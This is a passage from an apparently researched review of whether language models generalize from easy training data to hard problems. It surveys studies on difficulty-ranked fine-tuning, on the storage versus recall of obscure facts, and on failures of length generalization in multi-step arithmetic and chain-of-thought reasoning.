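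Kordi and colleagues came to a more pessimistic conclusion. They ranked the questions in each of six datasets by difficulty, using item response theory as described above, and divided each ranking into ten equal groups. They then fine-tuned a model on each group separately and tested it on the other nine.

The datasets were ARC, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro, MATH, BBH (reasoning tasks chosen because models did poorly on them) and MuSR, which includes murder mysteries of about 1,000 words. The seven models came from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families and had 1 to 14 billion parameters. All were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had already trained them to follow requests.

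The gains were largest when the training and test questions were similar in difficulty, and shrank as the gap widened. On MMLU-Pro, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on the easier questions after training on the easiest tenth, but the benefit faded quickly in the harder half. When the gap was wide enough, training sometimes made a model worse. On BBH, for instance, training on the hardest questions lowered accuracy on easy ones.

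The pattern varied by benchmark and model family. On ARC, training on any group had almost no effect. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved across a fairly wide range of difficulty, while the Llama models mostly didn't. The number of steps is one of the better predictors of difficulty on GSM8K, so the Qwen result suggests that training on short problems can sometimes prepare a model for longer ones. The same Qwen models generalized less well on MMLU-Pro, which requires much more specialized knowledge, and this is some evidence against the hypothesis that long chains of reasoning are the main obstacle.

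Some of the losses may have causes other than difficulty. When Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models on the solutions that come with MATH, they all got worse. This suggests that fine-tuning on an unfamiliar style of answer can do damage by itself. For the experiment, they had to replace these solutions with correct ones written by Qwen and Llama models. The models' answers also had a limit of 256 tokens (word fragments), which is tight for a competition problem, so a model could improve just by learning to write shorter solutions.

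Chance may also affect the results on the smaller datasets. Kordi and colleagues used one random seed, while Hase and colleagues used five, and a tenth of MuSR is about 76 questions, so a single question moves the score by 1.3 points. The larger datasets don't have this problem, as a tenth of MMLU-Pro is about 1,200 questions.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Kordi and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the claim that easy data is enough for hard tasks. The experiments differ in several ways:

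| | Hase and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difficulty measure | Mostly human | Answers of thousands of models |
| Levels | Two or three | Ten |
| Main type of model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
| Training | 8–10 examples in the prompt, or 160 examples | Full fine-tuning on a tenth of a dataset |
| Comparison | No examples, and hard examples | The model before fine-tuning |

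The same result can look good or bad depending only on what it is compared with. If a model gets 40% of the hardest questions right before training, 43% after training on easy questions and 46% after training on hard ones, Hase and colleagues would report that easy data recovered half of the gap, and Kordi and colleagues a gain of three percentage points.

In any case, they couldn't have calculated the share recovered, because they didn't test any model on the group it was trained on. The nearest substitute is a model trained on a neighbouring group.

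On ARC, the benefit of training depended heavily on the type of model. Ten randomly chosen examples raised Llama-2-70b from 86% to 92% on ARC as a whole, and easy examples recovered nearly all of the gain on hard questions. The instruction-tuned models had already learned to answer questions, and fine-tuning on ARC barely improved their accuracy at any level of difficulty. These results are compatible because easy examples can fully substitute for hard ones whether the hard ones add six points or none.

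Kordi and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to their measure of difficulty. This is a good explanation for MMLU. Because grade level is such a poor predictor of difficulty for models, many high-school questions are hard for them and many college questions are easy. Training on high-school questions and testing on college ones may therefore involve almost no increase in difficulty for a model.

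However, the difficulty measure can't fully explain these results. Hase and colleagues also sorted questions by the loss of smaller models, and easy data still recovered most of the gap. A human measure can also produce the pattern that Kordi and colleagues found. In *Easy2Hard-Bench*, Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) ranked competition mathematics problems by how many students had solved them and divided them into seven levels. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo on one level at a time. The model did best when training and test problems were about equally difficult, and the same was true on GSM8K. Training on the harder levels generalized much worse than training on a mixture of the same size.

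The amount of training more likely explains why some models got worse. Solved examples in a prompt leave the network unchanged, and QLoRA made about 12 small updates to its added parameters. Five passes through a tenth of MMLU-Pro, eight questions at a time, update the entire network about 750 times. This gives a model many more chances to learn habits that suit easy questions but not hard ones, such as answering with little reasoning.

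The training method also matters. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports experiments with planning problems in which the size of a graph determines the problem's complexity. Training on small graphs improved results on large ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, the method Kordi and colleagues used.

Both studies found that the benefit of easy data declines when the gap in difficulty is large enough, as Kordi and colleagues acknowledge, but they disagree about how soon that happens. The measures used by Hase and colleagues are usually the relevant ones for a human supervisor, while the ten levels are more relevant when a weaker model does the labelling.

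### Is hard data better if it is available?

Easy data could be good enough and hard data could still be better. Several experiments have tested this with correct labels for both.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?*, tested whether models that solve a hard problem also solve an easier version of it. An easy question might ask how many bedrooms are in two houses with three bedrooms each, and the hard version how many windows there are if each bedroom has two. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 2,500 GSM8K problems and varied the share of hard problems, meaning those with many steps. With a larger share of hard problems, the model was more likely to solve the easy version of a problem whose hard version it could solve, although a mixture of 80% hard and 20% easy problems worked better than hard problems alone.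 These results measure consistency, which can improve without the model solving more hard problems.

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) make a stronger claim for hard data in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*. They used GRPO, a type of reinforcement learning in which a model answers the same question several times and learns from the differences in reward between its answers. They trained models for the same number of steps on either the hardest or the easiest tenth of GSM8K, ranking the problems by how often each model solved them before training.

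| Model | Gain from easiest tenth | Gain from hardest tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 points | 34.2 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 points | 39.4 points |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 points | 37.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 points | 40.3 points |

With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a question if all of its answers get the same reward. If it answers eight times and is right every time, no answer is better than the average, so the update from that question is zero. On the easiest problems, Qwen3-4B's answers differed in reward in only 4% of training steps, compared with 34% on the hardest. The figure for Llama-3.1-8B on its easiest problems was 21%. It started out weaker, so it could still learn from these problems, and it gained almost as much from them as from the hardest ones.

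Pikus and colleagues also report that Qwen3-4B improved on AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, only when trained on hard problems. The evidence is thin because the test had only 15 problems, and the improvement from 33.3% to 40.0% amounts to one more problem solved within eight attempts.

More recent results don't settle on one side either:

- *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* describes a translation system that has to use the correct technical terms. Its developers found that the system got 89.9% of the terms right after training only on hard examples, and 78.7% after training on the same amount of easy data.
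- *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) found the reverse for models that process images as well as text. Fine-tuning on data that was 13.5% hard examples led to lower accuracy on unfamiliar tests than fine-tuning on easy and medium examples alone. The hard examples caused the largest changes to the network.
- *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) compared GSM8K with very difficult mathematics problems in on-policy distillation, where a model writes its own answers and a stronger model guides it. The final scores were within two points of each other, and training on a wide range of difficulty generally did better than either.

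A mixture of easy and hard data beat hard data alone in three of these experiments (Ding and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and *Every Coin Has Two Sides*). But someone who can label only easy questions can't make such a mixture. The results of Pikus and colleagues suggest that this restriction could become a bigger handicap as models improve, at least for reinforcement learning. The problems people can label reliably will increasingly be ones that the model always gets right, and a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from those.

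## What can easy training data do when the difficulty is an obscure fact?

Two models can give the same wrong answer to the question about Michio Sugeno's award for different reasons. One may never have learned who won, while the other may have stored the name during pretraining but fail to produce it. Easy training examples might help the second model, but they can't supply the missing name to the first.

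| State of the fact | What the model does with a question about it | What easy examples could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored and recalled | Produces the answer | The form of the answer |
| Stored but not recalled | Gives a wrong answer despite having the fact | How reliably the model retrieves what it has stored |
| Absent | Guesses | Whether the model guesses or admits that it doesn't know |

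The grade-level results of Hase and colleagues can't separate these cases, because a college question may depend on a fact in any of the three states.

### Telling storage from recall

Calderon and colleagues wrote ten questions about each of their 2,150 Wikipedia facts. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test storage, they give the model the Wikipedia text leading up to Paterson's name and have it either continue the text or answer a question about who the bassist was. To test recall, they remove the text and ask who the bassist was or, in reverse, which band Paterson formed with the three musicians. Each recall question comes in two wordings, and each of the resulting four questions also has a multiple-choice version.

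The model answers every question eight times and passes if more than half of its gradable answers are right. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either storage test, but it counts as recalled only if the model passes all four recall questions. The standard for recall is therefore stricter, which explains part of the gap between storage and recall. A model with an independent 93% chance of passing each recall question would pass all four only 75% of the time. But GPT-5 failed to recall 17% of its stored facts even when only the two direct questions counted, so the definitions don't explain the whole gap.

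The 13 models were four Gemini and four Gemma 3 models from Google and five GPT models from OpenAI. Larger models stored many more of the facts. The smallest Gemma model, with 1 billion parameters, failed to store 85% of them, compared with 23% for the largest, with 27 billion. In larger models, a greater share of the errors came from facts that the model had stored but couldn't recall.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

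Rarity affected recall much more than storage in the strongest models. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

| | Rare facts | Popular facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled without a chain of thought, if stored | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Recalled with or without one, if stored | 83.4% | 95.9% |

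Out of 100 rare facts, Gemini 3 Pro therefore recalls about 60 directly and another 19 with a chain of thought. It has stored about 16 more that it can't recall either way, and the remaining 5 or so appear not to be stored. Page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training data, so results could be worse for the facts that appear there least often.

Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the direction of the original text and 74% in reverse. Researchers call this pattern the reversal curse. Many attribute it to models learning a link between two names in one direction only, but the multiple-choice results count against that explanation. When they could see the options, nine of the models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. A model can sometimes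 pick the right option by ruling out the others, so a correct choice is weaker evidence of stored knowledge than an unaided answer. Still, if the link were missing in one direction, reversed questions should have been harder in both formats.

Changing the wording of a question made no detectable difference in any of 104 statistical comparisons. This is a little surprising, because other studies have found that models are sensitive to wording.

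### When recall takes steps

A chain of thought recovers 40–65% of the facts that a model has stored but can't recall directly, even though none of these questions requires the model to combine facts. It seems to help mainly with retrieval, rather than by letting the model work out answers from other facts, because it recovered at most 20% of the facts that a model hadn't stored. It could also help by making answers more varied, so that at least one of the eight is more likely to be right. Calderon and colleagues rule this out for models trained to reason, because a chain of thought also increased the number of questions that these models got right almost every time.

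Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, describe two ways this could work. Writing more words gives the network more computation before it has to answer, and writing down related facts can help it recall the right one. A model trying to recall where Oasis played their first gig might write that the band came from Manchester, list clubs there, and arrive at the Boardwalk. But models that invented facts along the way were more likely to answer wrongly.

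This makes the two kinds of difficulty harder to tell apart. A question with almost no compositional depth can take several written sentences to answer, and a mistake in one of them can spoil the result, as in a long calculation. The steps differ in kind, though, because the standard method of multiplying 7 by 49 requires carrying the 6, whereas a model can arrive at the Boardwalk through many different intermediate steps or none. A supervisor can also look up the answer without following the model's steps.

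By default, reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they could. Ma and Hewitt, in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), found that four reasoning models recalled facts better when told to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics. A supervisor can therefore elicit some obscure facts with a better prompt and no labelled examples.

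### Facts that a model never learned

Earlier research attributed most failures on obscure facts to how rarely those facts appear in pretraining data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions with about 10 such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

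To check that the documents were the cause, they retrained a smaller model after deleting every matching document for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that originally had many matching documents. The questions about rare facts weren't harder in themselves. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on them, and so did models given the right paragraph.

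Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated the trend across model sizes and estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on facts with fewer than 100 relevant training documents. That estimate now looks too high, given how many rare facts Gemini 3 Pro has stored, although the two studies used different questions. Kandpal and colleagues also didn't test separately whether BLOOM had stored a fact, so it may have stored but been unable to recall some of the facts it seemed not to have learned.

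A supervisor who knows a fact that the model lacks could try to add it through fine-tuning, but this can do damage. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this with PaLM 2-S, a Google model that is now old. They asked it each question with ten different sets of solved examples in the prompt, and sorted the facts into four groups:

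- **Highly known:** its most probable answer was right with every set of examples.
- **Maybe known:** its most probable answer was right with some sets but not others.
- **Weakly known:** its most probable answer was always wrong, but it sometimes gave the right one when it picked answers partly at random.
- **Unknown:** it never gave the right answer.

They then fine-tuned the model on one group at a time and tested it on other facts from all four groups. They stopped training when the model did best on a separate set of questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the test.

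| Training facts | Highly known | Maybe known | Weakly known | Unknown | All test facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly known | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 0.6 | 40.5 |
| Maybe known | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 1.0 | 43.6 |
| Weakly known | 95.0 | 59.2 | 8.6 | 0.4 | 39.2 |
| Unknown | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 37.5 |

For weakly known and unknown facts, training on the easiest facts worked about as well as training on other facts from those groups. But the model still failed on more than 90% of the weakly known facts and nearly all of the unknown ones. Facts of intermediate difficulty were the best training data overall.

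Longer training made the model less accurate. It learned unknown facts slowly, and as it learned them, it began to get other facts wrong. After 50 passes through a training set of unknown facts, its accuracy on highly known test facts had fallen from 95.6% to 55.8%. Gekhman and colleagues estimated that overall accuracy falls by 8.3 points times the fraction of the training set made up of unknown facts the model has learned. If half the training facts are unknown and the model learns them all, the estimated loss is about 4.2 points, which matches the drop from 43.0% to 38.8% in the experiment with that mixture.

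The damage also spread to other types of question. For example, learning unknown facts about where places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. One explanation is that the model learns a general habit of giving answers that its stored knowledge doesn't support. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a more specific finding, that the words of a newly learned answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

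A supervisor can instead train the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about unknown facts. With the same half-unknown mixture, the model trained this way answered only 58.7% of the test questions, and 61.8% of those answers were correct. Wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22% of all questions, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to 36%. The supervisor needs to know which questions the model can't answer, but not the obscure answers themselves.

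### Are well-known facts better training examples?

One experiment suggests that training on well-known facts works better than training on obscure ones, even for answering questions about obscure facts. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) built two training sets with the same types of question and the same answers, so that only the fame of the subjects differed. For example, the answer to every question about an occupation was "actor". One set had questions about people such as Vanessa Angel, whose Wikipedia page had 157,667 views, and the other had questions about people such as Edwin Wallock, whose page had 68.

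On test questions with other answers, the model got 44.5% right after training on famous subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones, compared with 20.1% before training. The two training sets worked about equally well for the most popular test subjects, but the advantage of the famous set grew as less popular ones were included.

Ghosal and colleagues explain this by a shortcut that the model learns. If it has stored facts about Edwin Wallock only weakly, it can fit the training example more easily by learning to answer "actor" to questions about occupations than by retrieving anything about him. It then attends less to the name in the question, which also makes it harder to retrieve what it has stored about other people. With Vanessa Angel, retrieving the stored fact works, so training strengthens retrieval instead. Ghosal and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified one-layer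 network, and found the predicted drop in attention to names in a Llama model with 7 billion parameters.

Reinforcement learning gives nearly the opposite result. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for correct answers to factual questions, without letting them write a chain of thought. They removed test questions about any fact that appeared in training. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 30.2% to 46.4%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers didn't help it.

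The gain came mostly from facts the models could already produce some of the time. Before training, Yang and colleagues had each model answer every question 128 times. Of the test questions a model initially got wrong, training fixed about 52% of those it had answered correctly in 9 to 16 of the 128 attempts, but only 6–13% of those it had answered correctly in none. With 256 attempts, the original models could produce most of the answers that the trained ones gave on the first try. On SimpleQA, where the models started at 4–5% accuracy, no training method made a meaningful difference.

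They also compared training sets of equal size. Training on facts that a model got right in at least 65 of 128 attempts gave 31% of the gain from training on the full dataset, while training on facts it never got right gave 83%. By this comparison, easy data gives about 37% of the gain from hard data (31 divided by 83), though this was measured on an ordinary test set rather than on obscure facts alone.

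These results probably seem to conflict because the two training methods differ. Fine-tuning pushes a model towards the given answer even if the model can't retrieve it, so the model may learn to guess. Reinforcement learning strengthens only answers the model produces, so a model that hasn't stored the fact is rarely or never rewarded and learns little. But if the fact is stored, a rare correct answer can strengthen whatever retrieved it.

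A "hard" fact here is one the model struggles to recall, but a supervisor with an encyclopedia can label many such facts and has no reason to train only on easy ones. The restriction to easy data matters for specialist facts that nobody available can verify. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) shows that better retrieval can carry over between unrelated types of fact, but it trained on rare facts and improved recall of common ones. A supervisor who can verify only common facts needs training on those facts to improve recall of rare ones.

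### What do easy labels teach a model to look for?

The case for elicitation assumes that pretraining has already taught a model what truth is. If so, a few labels only have to indicate that truth is the concept the user cares about. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme version of this idea in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, without giving the model any labels. Their algorithm searches for a set of true/false labels in which the model can predict each label from the others, and which contains no simple contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both being labelled true. They then fine-tune the model on these labels.

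On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this method worked as well as training on correct labels, although the original model often did no better than chance. So the model could already distinguish true answers from false ones and only had to be directed to do so. The method did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, because the model had no reason to connect this with quality.

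Easy labels could rule out some wrong concepts, but not others. On easy questions, the true answer is usually also the one that most people would give and that an expert mentioned in the prompt would endorse, so a model could match every training label by learning to give any of the three. On obscure facts, these answers can differ. If most people believe that someone more famous than Sugeno won the award, a model that has learned to give the popular answer will name that person, even if it has stored the correct name.

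In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when another feature competes with truth. They trained a linear probe on very easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge harder material. They compared it with probes and prompts that used no correct labels, and with combinations of the two approaches. The first tests used Llama 3.1 8B and pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong.

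When the prompt added that a professor favoured one of the answers, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The loss seems to depend on how prominent the other feature is to the model.

Political statements from a fact-checking website caused a more complete failure. The prompt was about whether each statement was factually correct, but the answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its truth for every method except some combinations of many probes. A small model probably hasn't learned whether many of these statements are true. That would explain low accuracy, but not why the answers matched political leaning, which was unrelated to truth in the data.

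Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematical solutions with opinions on political questions that have no correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the opinions middling scores and reserve extreme scores for the mathematics. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. This share would be 50% if both kinds of statement had the same spread of scores, and close to 100% if the opinions all had middling scores. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the share was below 60% for every method, although some methods ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time.

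These tests put easy data at a disadvantage, because comparing numbers is a narrow basis for learning about truth and the experiments included no fine-tuning or chain of thought. Opinions also differ from questions about facts the model lacks, because those questions have right answers. But a supervisor would want a middling score in both cases, and nothing in these results suggests that easy labels would produce one.

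### Which obscure facts are within reach?

Easy training data can elicit obscure facts that a model can already recall, directly or with a chain of thought. Gemini 3 Pro can recall about 79 of 100 rare Wikipedia facts in one of these ways. Easy examples can show the model what form its answer should take and encourage it to reason first, as long as nothing in the prompt favors an answer other than the true one.

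Models store the next 16 or so facts but can't recall them even with a chain of thought, and better training could help most with these. Training on easy examples seems to work much less well here. After such training, PaLM 2-S still got 91% of its weakly known facts wrong, and with reinforcement learning, easy examples produced less than a third of the full gain. Both results come from models much less capable than current ones, so the figures could be different today.

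Training on easy labels can't teach a model facts it didn't learn in pretraining, and neither can training on correct labels for other obscure facts. The first half of the hypothesis therefore holds only for facts the model learned in pretraining. This limit could exclude most of the obscure questions a supervisor cares about if the model is small or the subject is barely documented online.

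## Why do models fail on longer chains of steps than they were trained on?

For years, language models were poor at length generalization, which means solving instances of a task that are longer than any seen in training. Practice on small products, for example, wasn't enough for large ones, even though a model that knows the times tables and can carry and add has every piece it needs for long multiplication. There are three likely causes. A model may have learned a shortcut that works only on short problems, it may make small errors that add up, or it may have to answer before it has done enough computation.

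### Shortcuts in place of the procedure

The best-known demonstration is *Faith and Fate*, in which Dziri and colleagues tested models from 2023 on three tasks. The first was multiplying numbers with up to five digits. The second was a logic puzzle about a row of houses, with clues that determine who lives where and what they own. The third was picking the numbers with the highest sum from a list of whole numbers, without picking two neighbours. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the answer is 3 and 5. The standard solution, which uses dynamic programming, works backwards through the list and stores the best sum available from each position onwards.

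GPT-4 gave the right product for 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. Because it might have seen too few examples, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned the older GPT-3 on as many small problems as they could afford: about 1.8 million multiplications, 142,000 lists of up to five numbers, and 41,000 puzzles with up to four houses. GPT-3 became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones.

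They then trained GPT-3 on complete worked solutions, which showed every digit product, carry and partial sum. This is about the best data that a supervisor limited to short problems could provide. The model was again nearly perfect on problems within its training range, but it failed completely on problems with deeper or wider computation graphs.

Longer training didn't help either, though some networks start to generalize long after they have fitted their training data (called grokking). Dziri and colleagues spent $50,000 on 60 passes through the multiplication questions and $40,000 on 40 passes through the worked solutions, and saw no improvement on larger products. To check whether the problem was the way GPT-3 splits numbers into chunks, they also trained a smaller model, GPT-2 XL, from scratch on 90 million examples with one token per digit. It still couldn't multiply two three-digit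 numbers.

What the models had learned instead was partly a set of patterns linking a few input digits to a few output digits. Dziri and colleagues measured how useful such patterns could be with relative information gain:

```
relative information gain = (H(Y) - H(Y|X)) / H(Y)
```

H(Y) is the uncertainty about an output digit, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty left after certain input digits are known. The gain is 0 if those inputs give no information about the output digit and 1 if they fully determine it. The last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their product, so the gain is 1. For example, 7 × 49 must end in 3 because 7 × 9 is 63. The first digits of the two numbers give a gain of about 0.79 for the first digit of the product, but only about 0.09 for its second digit. This is consistent with the models' answers, which often had the right first and last digits when the whole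 number was wrong.

Dziri and colleagues also found that the partial calculations behind correct answers had appeared more often in the training data than those behind wrong answers. They conclude that the models match fragments of calculations they have seen instead of following a general procedure. This evidence is only a correlation, and some fragments, such as those with many zeros, may be both common and easy.

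### Where in the chain the errors occur

When a model writes out its steps, one can compare each value with the correct computation graph. Dziri and colleagues sorted the values into four types, which the last carry in 7 × 49 can illustrate:

| Type | Example | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully correct | 28 + 6 = 34 | Everything up to this point is right |
| Local error | 28 + 6 = 35 | The inputs are right but the sum is wrong |
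| Propagation error | 28 + 5 = 33 | The sum is right but the carried 5 is wrong |
| Restoration error | 28 + 5 = 34 | The sum is wrong but the value is right |

Almost all values in the first layers of the graph were fully correct, but the share fell towards zero in later layers. Propagation errors were usually more common than local errors. Dziri and colleagues infer that the models had memorized single steps but couldn't plan and combine them. The data don't establish this, because a single local error makes every later value that depends on it wrong. Even a model with a perfect plan would show mostly propagation errors in the deeper layers if it occasionally got a step wrong.

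The restoration errors are better evidence of shortcuts. They were common in the puzzles and the list task. When the model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size missing from the training data in that test, 82.3% of its correct final answers came with at least one error in the steps. The model must have reached many of these answers without relying on the calculation it wrote down. An automatic check of the final answer would have rewarded all of them.

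GPT-3 went from near-perfect to near zero once the problems were larger than those in its training data, a drop too sudden for occasional slips to explain. If a model solves 99% of problems of one length and its accuracy per step stays the same, it should solve about 98% of problems twice as long. GPT-3 must therefore have become much worse at the individual steps, as one would expect from a model that has learned a shortcut.

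### Small errors over many steps

A model that has learned the right procedure will still slip sometimes. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, errors on different steps are independent, and a single error ruins the answer. It then completes n steps correctly with probability p^n. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives the length at which the model succeeds half the time:

```
p^n = 0.5
n × ln p = ln 0.5
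n = ln 0.5 / ln p
```

| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Length at 50% success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 35% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 6,931 steps |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that short tests hide progress. An improvement from 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy per step barely shows on ten-step problems, but it lets a model handle chains ten times as long.

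A supervisor who can label only ten-step problems will find few errors to correct in a model with 99.9% accuracy per step. The model fails about one in a hundred of these problems, even though it fails half of all 693-step problems. Pikus and colleagues encountered a similar difficulty with reinforcement learning, where a model learned nothing from problems it always solved.

The formula counts all the steps an answer needs, whether or not they depend on each other. A hundred separate sums that must all be right have the same chance of success, p^100, as a chain of a hundred steps. Errors therefore accumulate with the amount of work, and compositional depth matters only to the extent that it adds to the work or makes later steps harder.

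The assumption that one error ruins everything is also doing a lot. Dziri and colleagues allow for some recovery in their own analysis. If ε is the chance of an error at each step and c is the chance that a model on the wrong track gets back to the right value, the probability s of being right after n steps is:

```
s(n) = (1 - ε) × s(n-1) + c × (1 - s(n-1))
```

The first term covers a model that was right and stays right, and the second covers a model that was wrong and recovers. As n grows, s approaches c / (c + ε). Dziri and colleagues treat recovery as luck, which makes c very small. With a 1% error rate and a 0.1% chance of recovery, the success rate settles at 9%. But if a model rereads its work and has a 10% chance of repairing an earlier mistake at each step, the success rate settles at 91%, however long the chain gets. Their claim that failure is nearly inevitable on long problems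 therefore depends on models being unable to correct themselves.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

One error can also make later ones more likely, which breaks the independence assumption in the other direction. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no factual recall or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "table" is 14 and "river" is −30, the total goes from 0 to 14 to −16.

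The experiments used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without a chain of thought. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. If its error rate were constant, it would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce this result, far higher than its error rate on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no stored knowledge and the smaller ones could do a single step nearly as well.

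Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation got longer. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, and varied how many were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone caused some of the decline. The model did worse as they put more errors into the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. A plausible reason is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has been going, and a text full of mistakes will probably contain more.

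Very large models, with more than 200 billion parameters, performed almost perfectly after 100 turns of correct history but were still vulnerable to errors in it. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length didn't have this weakness. In thinking mode, the Qwen3 models' accuracy stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their chains of thought didn't refer back to the earlier answers, and deleting the history also helped models without this training, so the training may help partly by stopping models from drawing on their earlier mistakes. Prompting a model to check its answers didn't fully solve the problem.

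### A fixed amount of computation per token

The third cause is the network's fixed number of layers. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, passes each token through the same stack of layers. Each layer can combine information from many earlier tokens at once, so a transformer can do a lot of work in parallel, but it can't add layers when a problem needs more steps in sequence. A transformer with 80 layers has 80 rounds of processing before it must produce the next token, whether the question takes five dependent steps or 5,000. This limits latent reasoning, which the network does without writing out steps.

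For instance, suppose a ball lies under one of five cups and a prompt lists a long series of swaps. A person would follow the ball swap by swap. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems within reach of fixed-depth circuits. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, such circuits can't follow the cups through an arbitrarily long list of swaps. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proved similar limits for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. To answer these directly, a network with a fixed number of layers would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem.

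A chain of thought removes the limit because each written token becomes an input for the next one. After every swap, the model can write down where the ball is and start again from there with all of its layers. Feng and colleagues proved that a transformer of constant size can solve their arithmetic and equation problems this way, along with many dynamic programming problems. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a transformer with T written steps can carry out roughly any computation that a circuit with T gates can. But the number of steps has to grow fast enough as the input gets longer. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) found that chains of thought add little power if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

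These theorems concern what a network could compute with some setting of its parameters, and they don't guarantee that training will find that setting. Dziri and colleagues point out that transformers can in theory solve all three of their tasks, so the fixed number of layers can't by itself explain why GPT-3 failed at them. GPT-3 also failed when it wrote out every step, so although a chain of thought makes a long computation possible, it doesn't make a model learn the right computation from short examples.

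In practice, models can complete far longer chains when they write out the steps. Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once, asked for the final total, and measured the greatest number of words at which each model was right at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open models of 2025, couldn't handle more than six words without a chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, handled over 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply an accuracy of about 99.99% per step.

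These figures measure the amount of work better than they measure depth, the number of steps that must be done one after another. Numbers can be added in any order, and someone with enough helpers could add 2,176 of them in 12 rounds by summing pairs, then pairs of those sums, and so on. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the task could in theory be done in parallel. Tracking a series of cup swaps would be a stricter test of depth.

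### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

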